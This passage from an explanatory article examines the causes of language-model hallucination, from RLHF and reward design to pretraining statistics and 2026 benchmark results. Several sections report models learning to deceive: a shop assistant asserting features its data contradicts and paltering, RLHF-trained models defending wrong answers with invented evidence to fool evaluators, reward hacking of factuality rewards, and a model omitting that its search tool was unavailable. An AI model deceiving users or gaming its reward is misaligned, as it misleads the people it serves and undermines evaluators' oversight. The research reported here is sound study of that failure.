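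Optimisation can destroy calibration even if raters have no preference for confidence, though the result above is often cited as evidence that RLHF teaches overconfidence. Suppose answer A is right 60% of the time on questions of a certain kind, and answer B is right the other 40%. The pretraining loss is lowest when the model gives A a probability of exactly 60%, but a reward for correct answers is highest when the model always chooses A.

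If 60% of raters prefer A to B, A's reward is about 0.4 points higher. With β at 0.1, the ideal policy raises the probability of A from 60% to about 99%. The model is now badly calibrated, but it is right more often. Always choosing A gives the right answer 60% of the time, whereas choosing A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time gives it 52% of the time.

A model that loses calibration therefore doesn't necessarily make more false statements. The loss mainly makes the model's probabilities less useful for deciding when it should abstain. Raters see only the wording of the answer, not those probabilities, and the GPT-4 figures don't measure whether the wording became more confident.

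*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) tested stated confidence more directly. The researchers attached confidence scores to answers and found that reward models tended to favour high scores whether or not the answers were good. A chatbot trained on such a reward can gain by claiming to be surer, without otherwise changing its answer. The bias may arise because raters prefer an assertive tone. It may also be an error in the reward model, since its training comparisons probably included few answers with explicit confidence scores.

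### An assistant in an online shop

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) used a simulated shop to test what a chatbot learns when users can't check its claims. A customer asks for a product with a certain feature, such as an 8K screen. The assistant sees a table of the products' features, but the customer sees only the prices.

The researchers took 1,200 of these scenarios and made three versions of each. The cheapest product had the feature in one version and lacked it in another, and in the third this information was missing. They compared small Llama models before and after RLHF aimed at immediate user satisfaction, and used another language model to classify the assistant's claims. The table shows the results for the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.

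| What the assistant's table showed | Training | Claimed the product had the feature | Expressed uncertainty | Claimed it lacked the feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has the feature | Before RLHF | 87.5% | 8.8% | 3.7% |
| | After RLHF | 97.8% | 1.0% | 1.2% |
| No information | Before RLHF | 20.9% | 62.3% | 16.8% |
| | After RLHF | 84.5% | 9.7% | 5.8% |
| Lacks the feature | Before RLHF | 11.8% | 26.3% | 61.9% |
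| | After RLHF | 67.9% | 6.3% | 25.8% |

Before training, the assistant usually expressed uncertainty when the table gave no information. Afterwards, it rarely did. This is close to the worked example with a catch rate of zero. But the assistant also learned to contradict the table, claiming that a product had the feature in 67.9% of the cases where the table showed it didn't. Rewarding confidence can therefore produce false statements even when the chatbot isn't unsure, as it did with the false bookings in Williams and colleagues' experiment.

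Liang and colleagues also tried to find out whether training had changed the model's beliefs or only its claims. They asked the model multiple-choice questions and took the probability it gave to "true" as its belief. Their Bullshit Index is

index = 1 − |r|

where r is the correlation between those probabilities and what the assistant tells customers. It is 0 if claims follow beliefs perfectly and 1 if they are unrelated. A model that always said the opposite of what it believed would also get 0, because a liar has to keep track of the truth.

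RLHF raised the index by 0.285. The researchers conclude that the model had become less committed to reporting the facts, though not much more confused about them. That conclusion depends on treating the model's answers to multiple-choice questions as its beliefs, which is convenient but debatable.

The shop is an extreme setting because the customer wants one particular answer, can't check it, and always finds good news more pleasing. On a broader set of 2,400 scenarios with 100 kinds of AI assistant, claims without evidence rose by 9.4%, compared with 55.6% in the shop. On political questions they rose by 4.2%. A language model classified statements into these categories of misleading speech, and people who tried to apply the categories barely agreed with one another, so the counts of plainly false product claims are easier to trust.

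Developers who count only false statements may also miss some of the harm. In the shop, the assistant increasingly used *paltering*, which means misleading people with statements that are literally true. For example, a financial assistant might mention a fund's strong past returns and leave out its high risk. After RLHF, paltering was associated with a bigger loss to customers than unsupported claims were.

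### Answers that persuade without being right

The most direct test of the whole argument is to train a model with ordinary RLHF and check whether people become worse at spotting its mistakes, which Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) set out to do in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*.

In one task, the model answered questions about long passages by choosing one of two possible answers and writing an argument for it. The researchers trained it with PPO against a reward model fitted either to people's judgements of similar arguments or to votes from Chatbot Arena. In the other task, the model wrote programs. Each problem had about 34 tests on average, and a program had to pass all of them to count as correct, but the reward depended on only the two easiest. The researchers chose that rule because people in a pilot study had typically tried two or three simple tests before deciding.

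They then hired 35 people to judge the answers about passages and 10 students with programming experience to judge the programs. These evaluators earned more for correct judgements and did not know which outputs came from the RLHF-trained model. They had three minutes for each passage and ten for each program.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval after RLHF | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted |
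|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, reward from judgements of arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Passages, reward from Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programs, reward from two easy tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

Wen and colleagues found that evaluators approved of more outputs after RLHF, but the outputs were hardly more likely to be correct. They measured how often people accepted wrong outputs using only the questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase in that rate can't come from a change in which questions the model got wrong. When the model was trained with one of the rewards, evaluators judging its answers about passages did worse than chance.

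The model had learned to defend wrong answers with selective quotations, invented evidence and subtly faulty reasoning. Its programs became harder to read and contained fewer of the common errors that people look for. The researchers also tried a detection method that had been nearly perfect at exposing a model deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did no better than chance on these models.

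The evaluators had little chance of reading the passages properly. Passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or perhaps 3,700 words, which would take most people around 15 minutes to read. The study therefore shows what happens when people can't check thoroughly, but doesn't measure how often real raters are in that position.

### An attempt to reproduce the result

Other researchers who hoped to build on the experiment later examined its code and found problems that change what the results show. During training, the code cut each passage to its first few hundred tokens. By GPT-4o's estimate, more than 86% of the shortened passages no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models received none of the passage, only the question, the two possible answers and the model's argument.

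Under those conditions, the model usually could not work out the right answer and the reward model could not have recognised it, but training could still reward a persuasive argument. When the critics reran the original code, the reward rose while accuracy fell slightly, to about the 50% expected from guessing. The models they trained gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

The critics then corrected the version that used Chatbot Arena votes. They replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can process much longer texts, and gave the whole passage to both the policy and the reward model. They also had the policy reason before choosing an answer. Reward and accuracy rose together, and accuracy reached about 70%.

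The critics also tried the new model and prompts with the shortened passages. Accuracy stayed close to chance, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return. Access to the passage therefore explains most of the gain in accuracy, but the original effect seems to have also depended on the model or the prompts, whose effects the critics did not separate.

The original team replied that they had limited the reward model's information by design. The model stood in for human judges who don't have time to check a long text, and earlier research had similarly limited the information judges received. They said that RLHF software commonly cuts long inputs, and that they had neither told the model to deceive anyone nor rewarded it for doing so. They still described the result as unintended, but accepted that intention is a matter of degree. The critics answered that the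 paper had not mentioned the shortened or missing passages and had described its training as standard.

The critics seem right that this was not a typical RLHF project. A developer who wanted correct answers would not hide the text from both the model and the judge. But the original experiment can still support the narrower conclusion that if a model can't find the truth and its judge can't check it, training can produce arguments that also mislead people, even people who have the text. When the critics made the truth available to both, training improved accuracy instead. Similarly, in the worked example, the incentive to guess weakens as raters catch more errors.

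The correction leaves much of the study untested. The critics did not repeat the human evaluations, the training on programs, or the training with the other reward for passages. The code had also cut off roughly a third of the programming problems, but the critics doubted that this explained most of the effect on programs. That result is probably the stronger part of the study, although its reward came from two easy tests rather than a model of human preferences.

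### The errors by Bard and Bing

The Stanford slides illustrate made-up facts with news reports about two chatbots that Google and Microsoft presented in February 2023. In an advertisement, Google's Bard suggested discoveries by the James Webb Space Telescope to share with a nine-year-old. Bard said the telescope had taken the very first pictures of a planet outside the solar system, but astronomers had taken such a picture in 2004 with a telescope in Chile. In the same week, Microsoft showed its new Bing chatbot summarising a financial report from the clothing company Gap. Bing gave the company's operating margin as 5.9%, but the figure in the report was 4.6%.

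Both chatbots stated a falsehood with complete confidence, and neither company noticed before showing it to the public. These errors are good evidence that people miss confident falsehoods, but very weak evidence about the cause, because a single answer can't show whether reward training made such mistakes more common.

Bard may simply have garbled a true report. NASA announced in 2022 that the James Webb Space Telescope had taken its first direct image of a planet outside the solar system, and a model with no reward training could easily change "its first" to "the first". Bard ran on a version of Google's LaMDA, and Google's 2022 description of LaMDA includes training on raters' labels and filtering out poor replies, but not reinforcement learning. The best-known example of hallucination blamed on RLHF may therefore have come from a chatbot trained without RLHF.

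Bing's error was different because the chatbot had the report to work from. It resembles the inventions that raters counted in InstructGPT's summaries. GPT-3 produced such inventions more often before any training on human feedback.

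## Other causes of hallucination, and what changing the reward does

GPT-3 often made things up before anyone had trained it on human feedback, so preference training can't be the only cause of hallucination. Researchers have proposed several other causes, and each leads to a different prediction.

| Proposed cause | What should happen if it is right |
|---|---|
| Rare facts in pretraining | Models make false statements before any further training, mostly about facts they have seldom read |
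| Imitation | Copying correct answers that a model doesn't know makes it guess more |
| Right-or-wrong grading | Rewarding only correct answers makes abstention disappear, even without raters |
| Raters' preferences | Training on comparisons makes abstention rarer, especially where raters can't check the answers |

All four could affect the same chatbot, so evidence for one doesn't rule out the others.

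### Facts that a model has read only once

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) shows how pretraining alone can produce false statements, using facts such as people's birthdays. No rule connects a name with a birthday, so a model can learn only the birthdays in its training data.

Suppose that 20% of the birthday statements in the training text are about people whose birthday appears only once. By an estimate due to Alan Turing, there is about a 20% chance that the next birthday statement would be about someone whose birthday isn't in the text. A model that writes like its training text will give birthdays for such people about that often, and each date has a 1 in 365 chance of being right. Nearly 20% of its birthday statements will therefore be false, even if the training text has no errors.

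Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved an early version of this result. The 2025 version covers answers to questions and lets the model say "I don't know". With at least 99% probability,

error rate ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once, m is the number of wrong answers available (364 for a birthday) and N is the number of training examples. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the share of the model's statements and the share of real training statements to which the model assigns a fairly high probability. If the two shares differed, scaling those probabilities up or down could lower the pretraining loss, so pretraining should bring δ close to zero.

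The guarantee is weak for small collections of text. With s at 20% and δ at zero, it implies an error rate of at least 8% for a million examples and 18% for 100 million. The theory also requires that possible falsehoods far outnumber facts. *Innovation* (2026) notes that one form of the 2023 bound gives no useful limit once the training text is large enough relative to the plausible statements it leaves out.

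Kalai and colleagues also prove a more general result, which links writing to the simpler task of sorting valid statements from errors. Roughly, a pretrained model's error rate in writing is at least twice its error rate in sorting an even mixture of valid statements and errors. This result also covers mistakes that don't come from missing facts. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3. DeepSeek-R1, which spells the word out first, counts letters reliably. Reasoning can fix that kind of error, but it can't supply a fact that was missing from the training data, such as a person's birthday.

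None of this makes hallucination inevitable. A program that answers from a fixed list and otherwise replies "I don't know" makes nothing up, but its output is unlike ordinary text, so its δ is large. Further training can also teach a model to abstain, though the model then loses this kind of calibration. The theorem therefore explains why a model guesses at the start of further training, but not why finished chatbots still guess. For example, the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates.

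### Copying answers the model does not know

In a 2023 talk reported by The Decoder, OpenAI co-founder John Schulman suggested that models can learn to hallucinate by imitating demonstrations. For example, a demonstration might ask for the title of the spin-off film about Han Solo and give the correct answer, "Solo". A model that already knows the title learns to state what it knows, but a model that has never read about the film learns to make things up, even though the demonstration is accurate.

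People who write demonstrations usually can't tell what the model knows, so they can't easily avoid this. Schulman expected the problem to be worse when a small model copies the answers of a larger one, because the larger model knows more.

In the InstructGPT work, GPT-3 made things up far less often after training on demonstrations, but this may not contradict his claim that copying demonstrations can teach a model to guess. OpenAI's tests supplied the source text. If the demonstrations for such tasks used only the supplied text, the model had all the information the contractor used, so copying the contractor's answers would not have taught it to guess.

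Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2025), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, tested the idea on trivia questions with Llama 2. They measured how unfamiliar each question was by counting the pretrained model's wrong answers in 12 attempts, and then fine-tuned three versions:

- One version copied the correct answer to every question. It gave more wrong answers as the test questions became less familiar.
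- Another copied "I don't know" for unfamiliar questions and the correct answer for the rest. It increasingly abstained as questions became less familiar.
- The last copied "I don't know" just as often, but for questions chosen at random. Its abstentions did not depend on how familiar a question was.

In a multiple-choice version, the correct answer to every unfamiliar training question was B or C. On unfamiliar test questions, the model came to split its guesses between B and C. Kang and colleagues conclude that a model learns a single guess that suits the unfamiliar training examples as a group, and uses it for any unfamiliar question, whatever the question asks.

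Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, found a large effect in a newer model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. They fine-tuned it on correct answers to factual questions, then tested it on four sets of questions that it had to answer from memory. False answers rose from 53.1% to 75.2%, and abstentions fell from about 15% to zero. Correct answers also fell, from 32.1% to 24.8%.

They also tried replacing the answer with "I don't know" wherever the model had failed in all of 256 attempts. This cut false answers to 33.5%, but correct answers fell to 19.9%. A model trained this way also declined to answer 91.3% of a set of school maths problems, although the original model solved 83% of them.

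Schulman had expected this. He thought demonstrations could teach a model how to express doubt, and reinforcement learning could then teach it when to do so. He saw reward training, which critics of RLHF blame for hallucination, as part of the solution. But he accepted the critics' point that raters reward "what's convincing, what sounds right".

### Why a guess never scores below "I don't know"

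Rewards can encourage guessing even when no human raters are involved. Most tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention, so guessing can raise a model's score but can't lower it.

Suppose one model knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions and abstains on the rest. Another knows just as much but guesses on the rest, and 20% of its guesses are right. With one point for each correct answer, the guesser scores 68 and the model that abstains scores 60, although the guesser makes 32 false statements. If each error subtracted a point, the guesser would score 36 and the model that abstains would still score 60.

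Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance. The exception was WildBench, in which a language model grades answers from 1 to 10. Even there, an answer that admits ignorance may score lower than a fair one that contains hallucinations.

They propose choosing a confidence threshold, t, and charging t/(1 − t) points for each error. If a model's chance of being right is p, answering beats abstaining when

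p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) > 0

Multiplying by 1 − t gives p − pt > t − pt, which simplifies to p > t. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 points for 75% and 9 points for 90%. Kalai and colleagues give 2 points for the 75% threshold, which must be a slip, since a penalty of 2 puts the threshold at two thirds.

They want test instructions to state the threshold, as some school examinations state their penalties for wrong answers. One model could then do best under any of the penalties by adjusting how readily it answers. If the threshold were left unstated, a cautious model could be best under one penalty and a bold model under another.

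The same reasoning works for any set of rewards. If a correct answer earns r, an error costs w and an abstention earns a, answering pays when

p > (a + w)/(r + w)

Kang and colleagues' experiments with reinforcement learning fit this rule. Without using raters, they gave 2 points for a correct answer and took away 3 for a wrong one. When they also took away 3 points for abstaining, the threshold for answering was zero, and the model guessed at random on unfamiliar questions. With no penalty for abstaining, the threshold was 60%, and the model increasingly abstained on those questions.

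The arithmetic is certain, but how much it affects commercial chatbots is less certain. A test can affect a chatbot only if developers train on similar rewards or use the results to choose between versions. Kalai and colleagues base their argument on how the tests work, not on an experiment that changes the grading.

### Models trained on checkable answers

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer. Much of their training uses problems in subjects such as maths and programming, where software can check the final answer. If raters' preference for confident answers were the main cause of hallucination, this training should not make it worse.

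*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets that included questions with unknown answers, false premises or missing details. Fine-tuning for reasoning made models 24% worse on average at declining to answer such questions, even in maths and science, which the training had covered. Using a larger model helped little.

*Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) reports much higher rates of hallucination on three benchmarks, including TruthfulQA, after large-scale reinforcement learning or training on long chains of thought. The researchers examined 200 cases from one benchmark and found that most of the errors came from faulty reasoning steps. They suspect that the reward causes this because it depends only on the final answer, so a chain of thought with false steps still earns full reward if that answer is correct.

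A model may also fail to use information it has about its own limits. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models have some internal representation of whether a problem can be solved, but often don't abstain when it can't. Right-or-wrong grading would produce this behavior, since it rewards only correct answers.

Other results point the opposite way. *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (2025) notes that two developers' reports conflict. DeepSeek-R1 improved on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, whereas OpenAI found that its o3 model hallucinated more. In the study's own tests, models generally hallucinated less if their developers had first fine-tuned them on examples and then used reinforcement learning with checkable answers. Models trained with reinforcement learning but without the examples did worse, as did *distilled*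 models, which are trained only to copy another model's reasoning.

The results for distilled models fit Schulman's prediction about small models that copy larger ones. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* included distilled models, so imitation may explain part of the rise in hallucination it found. Commercial reasoning models are also hard to interpret because their developers usually train them on preferences as well, and comparing two finished products can't separate the effects of reasoning training from those of preference training.

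### Rewards that separate errors from abstentions

Wei and colleagues avoided this difficulty by training the same model with different rewards. One reward gave 1 point for a correct answer and −1 for anything else, including abstaining by saying "I don't know". The other, which they call TruthRL, gave 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. A language model judged whether the answers were correct.

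The training method compares several answers to the same question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If a group contains only wrong answers and abstentions, the right-or-wrong reward gives them all the same score, and the model learns nothing from them. TruthRL's reward scores the abstentions higher than the wrong answers. When the group also contains a correct answer, both rewards score it highest.

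The table shows results for Llama 3.1, averaged over four sets of questions. The researchers had the model answer from memory and then with retrieved documents that might contain the answer.

| Training | Information | Correct | False | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | Memory | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| RLHF | Memory | 20.7% | 57.8% | 21.5% |
| Right-or-wrong reward | Memory | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0.0% |
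| TruthRL | Memory | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |
| None added | Documents | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
| RLHF | Documents | 42.9% | 49.6% | 7.5% |
| Right-or-wrong reward | Documents | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
| TruthRL | Documents | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |

Training with the right-or-wrong reward eliminated abstention, even though the reward depended only on correctness. The model made more false statements than before when it answered from memory, but fewer when it was given documents, because it found more of the answers. So rewarding correctness increased hallucination only when the model lacked information.

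TruthRL cut false answers by more than half in both settings. When answering from memory, the model lost only about one correct answer in a hundred. On questions that almost no method could answer, the TruthRL model abstained 84.5% of the time, while the model trained on the right-or-wrong reward answered nearly all of them falsely.

After RLHF, the model abstained more often when answering from memory, whereas critics of RLHF would predict less abstention. It also gave more false answers and far fewer correct ones. False answers fell on CRAG, the question set Wei and colleagues used for training, and rose on the other three sets. The comparison covers one small model that Meta had already trained on human preferences, so it shows the effect of more RLHF, not of RLHF from the start.

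Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for abstaining. The next table gives the results on CRAG with documents, and the confidence above which answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining, according to the earlier formula.

| Reward for abstaining | Answering pays above | Correct | False | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0% | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
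| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

As the formula predicts, the model abstained more as the threshold rose. When the reward for abstaining rose from −1 to −0.5, the model withheld another 15.2% of its answers. Comparing the rows suggests that only roughly one in six of these would have been correct. When the reward rose from 0 to +0.5, the model withheld another 9.7%, of which nearly two thirds would have been correct by the same rough estimate. The model seems to have been able to identify roughly which of its answers were doubtful, but the right-or-wrong reward gave it no incentive to withhold them.

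Wei and colleagues consider a reward of 0 for abstaining the best balance, but their measure of truthfulness uses the same points as that reward scheme. If users valued an abstention at half a point, the model trained with the +0.5 reward would score higher, 51.6 to 49.2. How confident a model should be before it answers depends on how much an error harms the user.

These experiments show that a model can stop abstaining and start guessing without being trained on human preferences. Raters may still have helped make commercial chatbots guess. A new reward that stops the guessing could work whatever the cause, so its success wouldn't show that the old reward was responsible.

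### When the factuality reward is wrong

Short answers are easy to check against an answer key. But a biography may contain dozens of statements, most of them true, so developers often need a reward model to estimate how factual it is. The reward model can be wrong about the same obscure subjects as the chatbot.

Kang and colleagues showed this by training reward models to judge whether answers were correct. Half of the training answers to familiar questions were correct. The answers to unfamiliar questions were all correct in one version of the training data and all wrong in the other. When tested on unfamiliar questions, reward models trained on the first version tended towards rating every answer correct, while those trained on the second tended towards rating every answer wrong.

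A chatbot trained against a reward model that scores doubtful claims too highly could earn reward by inventing details about little-known people. In experiments with biographies and with plots of books and films, Kang and colleagues found that overestimated rewards could seriously weaken training for factual accuracy. Exploiting these overestimates is reward hacking, even though the reward was meant to measure truth.

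One remedy is a conservative reward model, which gives low scores to answers it can't judge reliably. In one study, chatbots trained with such a model were more reliably factual than those trained with a standard reward model or by imitation alone. Ensembles of reward models are used for a similar purpose.

AI graders can also reward hallucination. Kalai and colleagues note that several popular tests use language models to mark answers, and that these graders occasionally accept a confident bluff. Wei and colleagues checked their results with three AI judges, which put TruthRL's rate of false answers on CRAG between 18.2% and 20.2%. The improvement therefore doesn't depend on one judge's errors, though all three may share some.

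A model can also do well on these measures by saying very little. Wei and colleagues' truthfulness score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of false ones. On MuSiQue, a set of questions that require several steps, every method they tested scored below zero, so a model that always replied "I don't know" would have scored higher. Developers who report fewer hallucinations therefore also need to report how often the model answers correctly and how often it abstains.

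Some researchers reward a model for correct facts in its chain of thought as well as for its final answer. *KnowRL* (2025) reports that this reduced wrong answers on SimpleQA by 20.3% for a model with 7 billion parameters, and that the model still did well on difficult science and maths questions. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* also proposes rewarding accuracy at each step. Such rewards should discourage a model from reaching correct answers through false reasoning, but they depend on a checker that can recognise false steps, and a policy can learn to exploit that checker too.

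### Error and abstention rates in 2026

The company Artificial Analysis runs one of the few public tests that count errors and abstentions separately. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version, which had 6,000 questions on 42 topics. The main score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so abstaining neither raises nor lowers it. When the test launched in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that leading models scored only slightly above zero.

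The test's "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model didn't get right, not among all questions. In April 2026, Artificial Analysis listed OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as the most accurate model, with 57% correct. A blog post from June, *Bigger models are not the way* (2026), gives it a hallucination rate of 86%. These figures imply that GPT-5.5 answered about 37% of all the questions wrongly and admitted ignorance on at most about 6%. The post gives hallucination rates of 48% for Claude Fable 5, 28% for the open model GLM-5.2 and 94% for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

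A revised version in October 2026 removed questions that had become too easy, so its results aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones. At the start of November, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* put Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first with a score of 54, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 answered the most questions correctly, at 68%. Gemini 4 Carbon had a hallucination rate of 11%, and another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, had the lowest, at 4%.

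These scores imply that, of all the questions, Fable 5.1 got 68% right and about 22% wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon got about 59% right and about 5% wrong, and it mostly abstained on the rest. Fable 5.1 therefore gave more correct answers, but also more than four times as many wrong ones. Argon's low rate is also due in large part to abstaining, since its absence from the top three scores implies that it answered fewer than half of the questions correctly.

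Most of the points Gemini 4 Carbon lost were for questions it didn't answer, not for false answers. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) took its score of 54 as a sign that even the best models are far from consistently reliable at recalling facts, which is fair as a comment on how much they know. By 17 November, the newer models Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra ranked first and second for correct answers, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

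Such wide differences between leading models suggest that hallucination depends heavily on how a developer trains a model to handle uncertainty. Companies don't publish enough detail about their rewards to show which part of the training matters.

Developers' own reports also show that abstention can rise or fall from one model to the next. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a set of notes on Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model answered "Unsure" 55.2% of the time and was wrong 12.1% of the time on a multilingual test of facts. In a later system card, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 abstained less than Mythos 5 on questions it had to answer from memory. Mythos 5.1 gave more correct answers and more wrong ones, and its net score was slightly lower.

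Progress has also been uneven within a single company. Anthropic said that Claude Sonnet 5, released in June 2026, hallucinated markedly less than Sonnet 4.6. A month later, in the system card for Claude Opus 5, it reported what it called a surprising number of cases in which the model confidently stated an answer it was unsure of.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the new model made substantially fewer factual errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in conversations where ChatGPT users had flagged a mistake. OpenAI warns that error rates in these conversations are much higher than in normal use. The comparison may also favor the new model, because earlier models had already failed in these conversations. Two Stanford researchers told Fortune (2026) that the system card doesn't always properly explain how OpenAI ran its evaluations.

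OpenAI also gave both models a task that needed a web search while the search tool was unavailable. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol was ten times as likely as GPT-6 Astra not to mention that the tool was unavailable. This omission resembles the false bookings in Williams and colleagues' experiment.
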